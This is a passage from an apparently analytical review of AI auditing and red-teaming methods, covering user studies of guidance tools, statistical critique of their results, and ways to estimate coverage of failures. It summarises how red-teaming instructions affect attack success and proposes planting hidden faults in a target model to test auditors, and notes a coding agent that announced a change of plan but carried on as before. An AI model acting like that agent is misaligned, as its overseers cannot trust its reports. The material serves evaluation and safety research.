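| Criteria used | Fewest | More than A | More than A | Most |
| Prompts and images | Baseline | No noticeable rise | More than A | More than A |
| Bookmarks per prompt | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Criteria written by the language model | – | – | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| Prompts written by the language model | – | – | 61.8% | 50.8% |

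People clearly tried more things with guidance, but it is less clear what they gained, because participants with both aids wrote only 21.6% of their criteria themselves. To write as many of their own as they did without help in version A, they would have needed 4.6 times as many criteria in total (1 / 0.216). Such a rise is unlikely in 15 minutes, so the suggestions probably replaced some of the participants' ideas as well as adding to them.

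Participants who wrote more prompts also did not write very different ones. Huang and colleagues compared the prompts within each session using embeddings from the language model BERT and found an average cosine similarity of 0.904. They conclude that most participants deliberately kept their prompts similar so that they could compare the results. That is plausible, but the instructions had already told participants to stay on one topic. The figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between prompts from the wedding group and the chef group, because embedding scores often occupy only part of their scale, as CLIP's do.

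### What a bookmark measures

Participants could bookmark a chart or image as evidence, and Huang and colleagues used the number of bookmarks as a rough measure of insights. Participants made fewer bookmarks in all the guided versions, and the fewest in C and D. The researchers suggest that participants who were given suggestions spent their time exploring instead of documenting, which fits what participants told them.

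The bookmark count is a weak measure, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A bookmarked chart may support three findings or none, and a finding written in the notes without a bookmark isn't counted. Dividing the count by the number of prompts makes it even harder to interpret. An auditor who saves five bookmarks from four prompts scores 1.25, but the score drops to 0.83 if the auditor then tries two more prompts, finds no problem with either and saves nothing. Huang and colleagues describe the fall from 1.2 to 0.8 as a loss of efficiency, but some of it may come from useful checks that found no fault.

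The audit reports are closer to what an auditor is supposed to produce. Almost all participants wrote about image quality, such as blurred details, distorted faces or a dish floating in the air. Many also commented on whether the images matched the prompt, and a few proposed explanations, such as that the model makes more mistakes when a scene contains more elements. Huang and colleagues found that guidance made the insights more diverse, and illustrated this with one participant's three reports. With version A, the participant commented on image quality and racial diversity. With version B, they added that the picnic blankets varied too little in colour, citing a chart from the tree. With version D, they noticed that the camera always faced people from the front.

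The example shows how each aid can lead to a particular observation. It does not show that the aids made the reports more diverse overall, because someone who studies pictures of picnics for 45 minutes will normally notice new things towards the end anyway. Huang and colleagues did not count how many themes the reports from each version covered.

### The effect of a fixed order

Everyone used version A first and version D last, so practice or tiredness could produce differences that look like effects of guidance. A participant who thought of race and clothing in version A could enter those criteria straight away in version D, which would raise the number of criteria. The same participant had already bookmarked the best examples, which would lower the number of bookmarks. Some participants said it was naturally hard to find new insights with the later versions.

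Huang and colleagues chose the fixed order to avoid a contrast effect, in which people who started with the full tool might judge the simple version by what it lacked rather than by its usefulness. However, participants rated the workload of all three versions in one questionnaire at the end, after seeing the full tool, so the fixed order can't have prevented a contrast effect in those ratings.

Comparing versions B and C avoids the problem, because both came second, after the same 15 minutes with version A. The numbers of prompts and images rose with suggestions alone but not with the tree alone. This is the experiment's best evidence that the suggestions themselves led people to try more prompts. But the comparison is between two separate groups of 12 people, and Huang and colleagues report no statistical test of it. A third group that used version A three times would have shown how much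 people change with practice alone.

### Workload and the p-values

After using the last version, participants filled in NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was and how well they think they did. Huang and colleagues compared the ratings with paired t-tests, which examine the difference between each person's two ratings, and corrected for multiple comparisons.

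A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equal. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the expected direction, which halves the p-value. The values Huang and colleagues report match one-sided tests. For self-rated performance, the test statistic was 2.685 with 24 people, which gives a p-value of 0.013 in a two-sided test and 0.0066, the reported value, in a one-sided test. The last column of the table doubles their corrected values to show what two-sided tests would give.

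| Comparison | Rating | Corrected p-value as reported | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| D with A (24 people) | Performance | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| D with A (24 people) | Mental demand | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| C with A (12 people) | Mental demand | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| C with A (12 people) | Effort | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| B with A (12 people) | Performance | 0.070 | 0.139 |
| D with B (12 people) | Performance | 0.175 | 0.350 |

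The improvement in self-rated performance with the full tool is no longer significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in mental demand with suggestions alone is still clearly significant. One-sided tests are legitimate if researchers decide beforehand that a difference in the other direction would not matter. This assumption is hard to defend here, because a tree full of criteria could well make an audit more demanding. The median mental demand was slightly higher with the tree alone than with neither aid.

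That slight rise also helps answer the objection about practice. If people had found the second version easier only because they were used to the task, the group with the tree should have reported lower mental demand too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the tree may have cancelled out the benefit of practice, but it makes the suggestions a more likely cause of the large drop in the other group.

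Huang and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that combining the two aids works better than either alone. The improvement in performance from the tree alone to both aids was not significant after correction, even with one-sided tests. Version D also always came last, which could have helped or hurt its results.

Participants rated the usefulness of the tree at 3.50 on average and the suggestions at 3.67, which Huang and colleagues interpret as generally helpful. But they describe the scales as having seven points, and if the scales ran from 1 to 7, both averages were below the midpoint of 4.

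### Breadth-first and depth-first auditors

Participants also differed in how they used the same version. Most tried many criteria on a few prompts. Nine averaged fewer than two prompts per version, and four of these spent most of their time looking for new criteria. One participant began with several rough criteria and wanted to try them all on the existing images before generating more.

Others kept rewriting the prompt. Two of them disliked their first images and tried to get better ones, watching how the output changed with each version. This shows an auditor how the target model responds to wording, but it can also turn an audit into an attempt to work around the fault. One of the two never got a satisfactory image and became frustrated. Another participant deliberately switched direction after going too far into one topic.

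Checking more criteria raises the risk of mistaking chance for bias. Suppose an auditor checks 20 criteria on the same 15 images, and each criterion has two possible values that the generator produces equally often. A split of at least 12 to 3 would occur by chance for about 3.5% of the criteria. If the criteria are independent, the auditor has about a 51% chance of seeing at least one such split and might report it as a bias. To test a suspicious criterion, the auditor can generate new images and check only that criterion.

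The earlier five-person trial of Vipera showed that suggestions can suit one style of exploration better than another. Huang and colleagues report that one participant was disappointed because the suggestions mostly offered new directions instead of ways to go deeper into the current one. Another wanted suggestions based on what they were inspecting, such as related criteria when they pointed at a bar in a chart.

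Huang and colleagues propose that future tools offer a "focus" mode for people who work in depth and a "discover" mode for people who work in breadth. The tool could detect the style by checking whether someone keeps adding nodes to one branch of the tree or spreads them across several. But matching guidance to the style may reinforce a habit the auditor would do better to break. Someone who has spent ten minutes on doctors' clothing may need a suggestion to look at the background more than another question about clothing. Nobody has tested whether tools should follow an auditor's style or work against it.

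### Browsing charts or building them

Studies of ordinary data analysis have compared guided and free exploration with better controls. Voyager, a tool from 2016, recommends charts of a table of data. It starts with one chart for each column. If the user selects a column, such as horsepower in a table of cars, Voyager also charts that column with each of the others in turn, which gives 14 combinations in a table with 15 columns. Ceneda and colleagues class this as directing, because the user chooses from a set of alternatives.

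The researchers compared it with PoleStar, in which people build each chart themselves by dragging columns into place. Sixteen students used one tool to explore a table of films and the other to explore a table of aircraft collisions with wildlife, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tables between participants, so practice did not always favour the same tool.

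Voyager showed people about 100 different combinations of columns, compared with 31 for PoleStar. Much of that increase was automatic, because Voyager draws charts whether or not anyone looks at them. The researchers therefore also counted the combinations people interacted with, for example by bookmarking a chart or keeping the mouse on it for at least half a second. That count was about 41 with Voyager and 27 with PoleStar. People did not bookmark more charts with Voyager, and they were about equally confident with both tools that their analysis had been comprehensive. However, 69% of the charts they bookmarked in Voyager included a column that the tool had added.

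Practice mattered even with this design. In their second session, participants interacted with about 25% more combinations and saved about 29% more bookmarks than in their first, whichever tool they used. An effect of that size could account for a modest rise in Vipera's counts, but not for the fall in its bookmarks.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Voyager for exploring, and 15 preferred PoleStar for answering a specific question. In response, Wongsuphasawat, Qu and colleagues combined the tools in *Voyager 2*. People build their own charts while the tool shows related ones beside them. They can also put a wildcard in place of a column to get a set of charts at once, for instance every numerical column plotted against the country where a car was made.

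They tested Voyager 2 against PoleStar with another 16 people, again in varying order. Participants interacted with 41 combinations of columns in Voyager 2, compared with 17 in PoleStar, where they built every chart themselves. They also interacted with 93% of the individual columns, up from 79%. The number of bookmarks again did not change significantly. People overwhelmingly preferred Voyager 2 for exploration but had no clear preference for answering specific questions. Combining manual control with suggestions therefore seems to have removed the disadvantage of the first Voyager. One participant worried that the related charts were so good that "I start thinking less".

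These studies are good evidence that suggestions make people look at more of a known set of possibilities. Whether this applies to auditing is uncertain, because Voyager works through a table's columns by rule and can't skip any, while Vipera's language model has no such list and its suggestions can start to repeat. Producing an extra chart also takes almost no resources, unlike running an extra prompt. Neither Voyager study measured whether the additional columns led to more important or more accurate conclusions.

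### Instructions as guidance

Auditors get some guidance from the exercise's instructions before they open a tool. Participants in the Voyager 2 study had to explore the data comprehensively, while Vipera's participants had to collect as many insights as possible. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers, and found that instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms with definitions.

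They then used AI models as testers to measure how much such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at one of three levels of detail, giving 45 sets in all. For harm to the body, the instructions might mention only physical harm at the lowest level, loss of life at the middle level, and how to make the poison ricin at the highest.

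The same language model wrote 100 attack prompts from each of the 45 sets, and an automatic procedure refined them. The researchers sent the prompts to five target models, for a total of 22,500 trials, of which 20,812 gave usable replies. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 counted as a successful attack.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
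| Harm named in low, medium or high detail | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with definitions of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The overall figures for instruction detail combine opposite patterns. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm may trigger the model's defences and that a narrow goal may leave the attacker fewer approaches to try. These results don't justify always giving broad instructions or always giving detailed ones.

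The evidence about examples is weaker, although the results look stronger. Rewriting the instructions did not change whether they had examples or definitions, so the researchers could compare only the five original sets. Any other difference between the organisations' texts could have contributed to the gap of seven percentage points. The researchers also did not control text length. They did assign the kind of harm and the level of detail to every original set, so those comparisons are true experiments.

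The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different problems they exposed. Examples could raise the success rate by giving the attacker a pattern to copy, but also make all the attacks alike. Some of HAAC's students described this danger when they found themselves imitating the suggested probes. A higher success rate is therefore not evidence that putting examples in the instructions helps an auditor who wants to find a wide range of problems.

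The study also had no human participants. Feffer and colleagues found similar patterns when they used a stronger commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target, but people may respond to instructions differently. With either kind of tester, if the instructions name only physical harm, a lack of reported psychological harm is weak evidence that the target model doesn't produce harmful content of that kind. Readers of the audit therefore need to know which harms the instructions named.

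### When to guide, how strongly and in what order

The table sets out the advice that follows from these studies and how far anyone has tested it.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Offer suggestions when people need to explore widely | Tested with people in both Voyager studies; Vipera's results agree, but its order was fixed |
| Let people work manually on a specific question | Participants preferred this or rated it equally; the studies did not measure whether their answers were better |
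| Look at outputs unaided before turning on suggestions | Not tested; based on one expert's account and comments from HAAC's students |
| Write down goals before starting | Not tested; one participant in Vipera's earlier trial worked this way |
| Change the strength of guidance during a session | Not tested in audits |
| Include examples in the instructions | Tested only with AI attackers and only for success rate |

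How strongly an interface guides auditors should depend partly on who needs the results. Ceneda and colleagues point out that prescribing a fixed sequence of steps can make analyses easier to compare and reproduce, and can help casual users. A regulator comparing two chatbots might therefore have both audit teams check the same criteria in the same order. But this procedure would be poor at finding unknown failures. Optional suggestions seem better for that, with a period of free exploration before or after them.

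The advice to look unaided first comes from one of the four experts in Vipera's experiment, who relied heavily on inspecting images directly and found this "super effective". The expert expected that if they had started with a version that gave suggestions, they would have relied on these and missed what the images showed. Nobody in the experiment started that way, so this is a prediction about one person's behaviour. The practitioners who tested a sentiment program with AdaTest++ offer some indirect support, since they received a ready-made list of topics and skipped open exploration.

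Writing down goals first may also make people fixate on them. For this reason, the researchers who tested Voyager did not ask participants to formulate questions in advance. In Vipera's earlier trial, planning helped the participant who counted players in mixed-doubles matches to test a definite idea, but nobody knows how it affected that person's chances of noticing something else.

Researchers could test directly whether the order of guided and free exploration matters. Half the auditors would start without suggestions and then switch them on, while the other half would do the reverse. Both groups would change topic at the switch. Researchers would then compare the ideas that each group had without suggestions. If those who started with suggestions had a narrower range of ideas, that would support the expert's warning. HAAC's experiment may already provide part of the answer, because about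 half of its students audited first with help and then without it.

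## How breadth of coverage is measured

Researchers need a measure of breadth to find out whether suggestions narrow an auditor's ideas or a map widens them. Coverage is the share of everything there is to find that an audit has found, so it cannot be calculated in an exploratory audit, where the total is unknown. An auditor who finds ten kinds of failure cannot tell whether the target model has only a few more kinds or many more.

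Software testers face a milder version of this problem, because they can count the branches in a program (the points where its code can go one way or another), whereas nobody can count the possible failures of a chatbot. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a security researcher who has spent a week running a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. The fuzzer has exercised 60% of the software's branches. The researcher can't tell how long it would take to reach 70%, or whether that is possible, because there may be branches that no input can reach.

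### What the measures reward

The simplest measures count what the auditor tried, such as prompts or criteria. They need no denominator, but fifty rewordings of one question count as much as fifty different questions, and a tool can raise the total by producing more items per click. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this about Amplio, where a slider set the number of new prompts. Vipera's count of criteria has a similar weakness, since a language model wrote most of them.

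Counting distinct topics keeps rewordings from inflating the count, but someone has to decide where one topic ends and the next begins. In the AdaTest++ study, participants did this by making folders. Rastogi and colleagues counted subfolders too, so a participant who kept subdividing religion, down to female priests in the Catholic Church, raised the count by exploring one subject in depth. Participants who audited the question-answering bot tended to sort by type of failure, while those who audited the sentiment program tended to sort by subject. The 27 topics they created are therefore not comparable units, and an auditor can always raise the count by splitting a folder.

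Instructions also affect which topics testers cover. *STAR* (2024) used clustering to compare dialogues from several red-teaming exercises. Its own testers' dialogues were most often about gender stereotypes and racial bias, which their instructions had named. Dialogues from exercises with more open instructions concentrated on other topics, such as malicious use and leaks of personal data.

With a fixed classification, coverage can be measured as the share of categories that testing has reached. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories an automated tester triggers, so six failures, one in each category, are enough for a full score. A fine classification makes a high score hard to reach. Park and colleagues list 12 attack strategies and 8 types of failure, which makes 96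 pairs, and a student who sends four probes can cover only about 4% of them. Some pairs hardly make sense, such as testing for a privacy leak by asking why a product is good. These pairs lower everyone's score, as unreachable branches do in code coverage.

Researchers also differ on when a cell counts as filled. Park and colleagues credited students with a strategy if they tried it, whether or not the chatbot failed, so a careless attempt counted as much as a good one. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks on AI agents, credits a technique only if it has succeeded at least once. Under that rule, an auditor of a well-behaved model will score low no matter how widely they search.

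Filled cells ignore repetition as well. Suppose two auditors each find 20 failures in five categories. One finds four in each, and the other finds 16 in one category and one in each of the rest. Both have filled five cells. *ASPIRE* (2026) therefore measures how evenly the findings are spread, partly with the Gini–Simpson index:

1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of findings in category k. The first auditor scores 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80 and the second 0.35. But a low score may accurately reflect a model with one dominant fault. The score is also easy to inflate. If the second auditor deletes 12 of the 16 similar failures, it rises to 0.69.

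The last common measure, spread in embedding space, needs no categories. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) takes the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of attacks. This measure favours a few distant topics over many neighbouring ones. If ten prompts form two tight groups of five, with a distance of 1 between the groups and almost 0 within them, 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the average is 0.56. Ten prompts on ten subjects, each 0.5 from all the others, average 0.50. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that varied embeddings don't necessarily mean varied styles of attack or types of harm.

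All the measures that count kinds of findings grow with the number of findings, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at an equal sample size. If one group of auditors finds 60 failures and another finds 40, a researcher can draw 40 at random from the larger set, count the kinds of failure, and average that count over many draws.

### One auditor and a group

HAAC's experiment shows that individual and group coverage can give different results. With help, 38 of the 71 students tried more strategies than they did without it, 26 tried the same number and 7 tried fewer. But group coverage was 100% in both conditions, because the students together tried every strategy each time.

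A score of 100% leaves no room for improvement, and most audits have far fewer than 71 people, but the paper's figures allow an estimate for smaller teams. Without help, only two students tried to extract private information, so a random team of five from the 71 would have had a 14% chance of including at least one of them. With help, at least four students tried each strategy, which raises the chance to 26% or more. For a strategy of median popularity, which 10 students tried without help and 21 or 22 with it, the chance rises from 54% to about 85%. The suggestions would therefore probably have widened a small team's coverage, at least by this measure.

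However, part of the gain comes from how coverage was measured, because the researchers counted strategies from the same list that the Scenario Generator worked through. The labelling may also have increased the gain. Each generated probe came with its strategy already attached, while the researchers labelled the students' own probes afterwards and put those that fitted no strategy, such as "recommend a gift under $50", under "Other".

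*AutoPI* has the same circularity, since its attacks come from the classification used to score them, but it includes checks. One check labels every successful attack from its text alone, so the attack counts toward the technique it shows, even if its author intended another. *AutoPI* also reports embedding diversity, which doesn't use the classification.

In HAAC, the number of product categories per student also rose. This is better evidence of wider exploration because the list of strategies contains no products, although an optional aid did suggest products with different risks. The number of distinct combinations of product, strategy and failure type rose from 3.2 per student without help to 4.1 with it. But the number of probes also rose, from 3.5 to 4.4, and nearly every probe was a new combination in both conditions, so this measure mostly reflects how many probes students sent.

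### Estimating the total from overlap

When no list exists, auditors can estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed. One method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch is marked. If 40% are, the biologist had probably marked about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

Two auditors can do the same with kinds of failure. Suppose they work separately on the same target model, one finds 12 kinds and the other 10, and 4 kinds are on both lists. The first auditor found 4 of the second's 10 kinds, or 40%. If that is also the first auditor's share of all kinds, the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. In general,

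N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each auditor found and m is the number they share. Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 kinds, so about 12 remain unseen and their coverage is about 60%.

The formula assumes that the auditors work independently and that every kind of fault is equally easy to find. Shared suggestions break the first assumption. If the same tool tells both auditors to try fake medical credentials, both will tend to find whatever faults that exposes. Their findings then overlap more, which lowers the estimated total even though the target model has as many faults as before.

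| Kinds on both lists | Kinds seen in all | Estimated total | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 60% |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 93% |

The auditors in the last row have found the fewest kinds of failure, but they appear to be almost finished. Obvious failures that everyone notices also make the estimate of what remains too low. Auditors with different specialisms make it too high, because their findings overlap less than chance would predict. The AdaTest++ participants had only two overlapping topics, but half of them were auditing a different program from the other half, so the formula would greatly overstate the number of topics left to find.

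Small numbers make the estimate imprecise even when the assumptions hold. In the example, one more shared kind of failure would lower the estimated total from 30 to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same kind of failure.

### Kinds that have appeared only once

A single auditor's records can also show how much is left. If most kinds of failure have turned up several times, new ones are probably rare. If many have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. The Good–Turing method, published in 1953, makes this precise. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives it in the form

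estimated share of the next items that will be of a known kind = 1 − f₁ / n

where n is the number of items and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If an auditor has collected 60 failures and 9 kinds have appeared once, about 9/60 = 15% of further failures will be of a new kind. To see why, take one failure out of the 60 at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 59 only if it was one of the 9 that appeared once.

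Böhme distinguishes this from the share of kinds still unseen. One estimate puts the number of species on Earth at 8.7 million, of which people have discovered 14%, but most animals that a walker meets belong to known species. To estimate the share of kinds seen, ecologists often use the Chao estimator, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes as relying on the ratio of kinds seen once to kinds seen twice. The usual form adds f₁² / 2f₂ to the number of kinds seen, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If the 60 failures fall into 20 kinds, of which 9 appeared once and 3 twice, the estimated total is 20 + 81/6 = 33.5. The auditor has seen about 60% of the kinds, but those kinds account for about 85% of the failures to come. The 85% may matter more to somebody deciding whether a chatbot is ready for ordinary use, but an auditor looking for a rare, disastrous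 fault should care more about the 60%.

An auditor who recalculates the estimate after each session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will often stop too early, because the estimate fluctuates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. This limit stays valid however often the auditor checks it. If the 60 failures came from 1,000 sessions, that chance would be about 9/1,000, or 0.9%.

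The method resembles a series of bets against the claim that new kinds are still common, for example that at least 5% of sessions would show one. In a simple version, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each session with nothing new and by 0.05 after each session with a new kind. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 62 sessions in a row with nothing new, the stake passes 20 (1.05⁶² = 20.6), and the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence. A tester who had fixed the number of sessions in advance would have needed 59, so being able to check the results at any time adds only three sessions here. In practice it adds more, because nobody knows when new kinds will become rare, so Li and colleagues spread the initial stake over every possible starting session.

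On records of people using coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing calculation, even when that calculation was not adjusted for repeated looks. Testers can also choose what counts as new. For example, they can count a failure as new if none of the fixes already in place would have prevented it, which suits an audit that has no classification of failures.

The basic guarantee requires sessions drawn at random from real use, and the extended version requires testers to know how their sample differs from real use. Exploratory audits seldom meet either condition. AdaTest steers its user towards failures, and Hodoscope's reading list puts suspicious actions first. A Good–Turing estimate from such an audit predicts what the same search would find next, which may be very different from what the public will encounter. Böhme found that the estimators worked reasonably well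 even for a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to earlier results, in tests on six programs that took 8.2 months of computing time. But a fuzzer generates far more inputs than a person can, and a few dozen failures give much rougher estimates.

### Stopping when little new appears

Researchers using grounded theory, a social science method from the 1960s, read their material without fixed categories, label what they see, and group the labels. They stop when new material adds nothing of substance, a point they call saturation. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a program that automates this method to analyse records of AI agents at work.

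One language model labels the behaviour in each record, and another groups the labels from each batch of 30 records into categories. A third compares these with the running list of categories and decides whether to add each one, merge it into an existing category, split a category or flag a problem. The program stops when additions make up less than 20% of these decisions for two batches in a row, so new categories can still be appearing when it stops. In 12 runs on records of coding agents, the median share of additions at the end was 5.6%, and the highest was 16.7%.

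Lu and colleagues tested the result on three sets of records for which experts had already written failure categories. GPT-5 judged which of these categories matched one of AutoTraceGT's.

| Records | Experts' categories recovered | Recovered by reading the records in one pass | AutoTraceGT's categories also on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (100) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
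| Research questions (50) | 73.7% | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Online shopping (50) | 90.9% | 63.6% | 88.9% |

AutoTraceGT recovered between about 74% and 91% of the experts' categories, well ahead of a single pass by the same model. Some of that lead may come from its longer lists (13 to 20 categories, compared with 10 to 12), which had more chances to match. GPT-5's judgements of the matches were probably not too generous, because when two graduate students checked 100 pairs of categories and disagreed with it, they had usually counted a match that it had rejected.

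The experts' lists were incomplete too, so recovering 91% of a human list does not mean finding 91% of the failures. The students examined the 17 categories that only AutoTraceGT had found. They accepted all 17 as real behaviours and agreed that 14 described failures, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then carrying on as before.

Saturation is good evidence that more records of the same sort, read in the same way, would mostly fit the existing categories, but rare failures may still be missing. A behaviour found in 1% of records has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of being absent from two batches of 30, while one found in 5% of records has a chance of under 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar calculation for tests in which nothing goes wrong. After 520 prompts without a harmful reply, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%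 fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. A run of records that adds no new categories at the end of an audit is similarly weak evidence about rare kinds of failure.

How quickly a run saturates also depends on how broad the categories are. In one run, AutoTraceGT created a category for faulty code edits that grew from 9 examples to 84, absorbing proposals about editing the wrong file and inserting the same code twice. An auditor who cared about edits to the wrong file would not find them listed as a category. When Lu and colleagues removed the instruction to prefer merging, one run produced 26 categories instead of 20 and still met the stopping rule.

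Merging also affects the Good–Turing estimate. If the auditor with 60 failures merges six of the nine kinds seen only once into larger ones, the estimated share of new kinds falls from 15% to 5% without any further testing. Auditors should decide how finely to divide failures before they calculate anything. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories can miss behaviours that the language model doing the coding overlooks. Giving the model more records won't reveal a behaviour it never recognises.

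### A study that would test breadth

Researchers could avoid the missing denominator by planting a known number of faults, such as 30, in a target model. They could do this through training or through hidden instructions, as Google DeepMind did when it tested its comparison agent. Half the faults should fall within the classification that the auditing tool uses and half outside it. If the tool's suggestions help people find only the faults within the classification, the tool mainly widens coverage of its own list. Each fault should appear in about 20% of the outputs to relevant prompts. An auditor who reads ten of those outputs then has an 89% chance of seeing the fault, so the results depend mainly on where people look.

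Each participant would audit two target models with different sets of faults, one with the tool and one without. The researchers would vary the order of the conditions and the pairing of tool and model. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly, but participants who use the tool first can still apply what it taught them when they later work without it, which may have happened in HAAC. The researchers should therefore also compare the two conditions using only the first sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 34 people for the paired comparison and about 128 for the first-session comparison.

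Independent judges should decide what each participant found, without knowing who had the tool, as Park and colleagues recommend. The judges would have to read the conversations as well as the reports, because machine-drafted reports like HAAC's are so much longer than those people write themselves that their length would reveal who had the tool. They should also use a classification that the tool has never had access to.

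Each person's main score would be the share of the 30 faults they found. For the group score, the researchers would form many random teams of two, five and ten people from each condition and calculate the share each team found together. If suggestions make everyone explore the same places, individual scores will rise while the scores of larger teams stay flat or fall. Since the researchers know the true total, they could also check how far shared suggestions distort the capture–recapture estimate.

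Some participants should audit an unaltered model, to show how often people report faults that nobody planted. Kaur's analysis explains why this rate matters. If teams report a fault 90% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, a team's failure to report it divides by nine the odds that it is present. If they report it equally often in both cases, a failure to report it is no evidence either way. Real faults may also be subtler than planted ones, so the judges should record every unplanted fault that participants report and check whether it reappears in new outputs.
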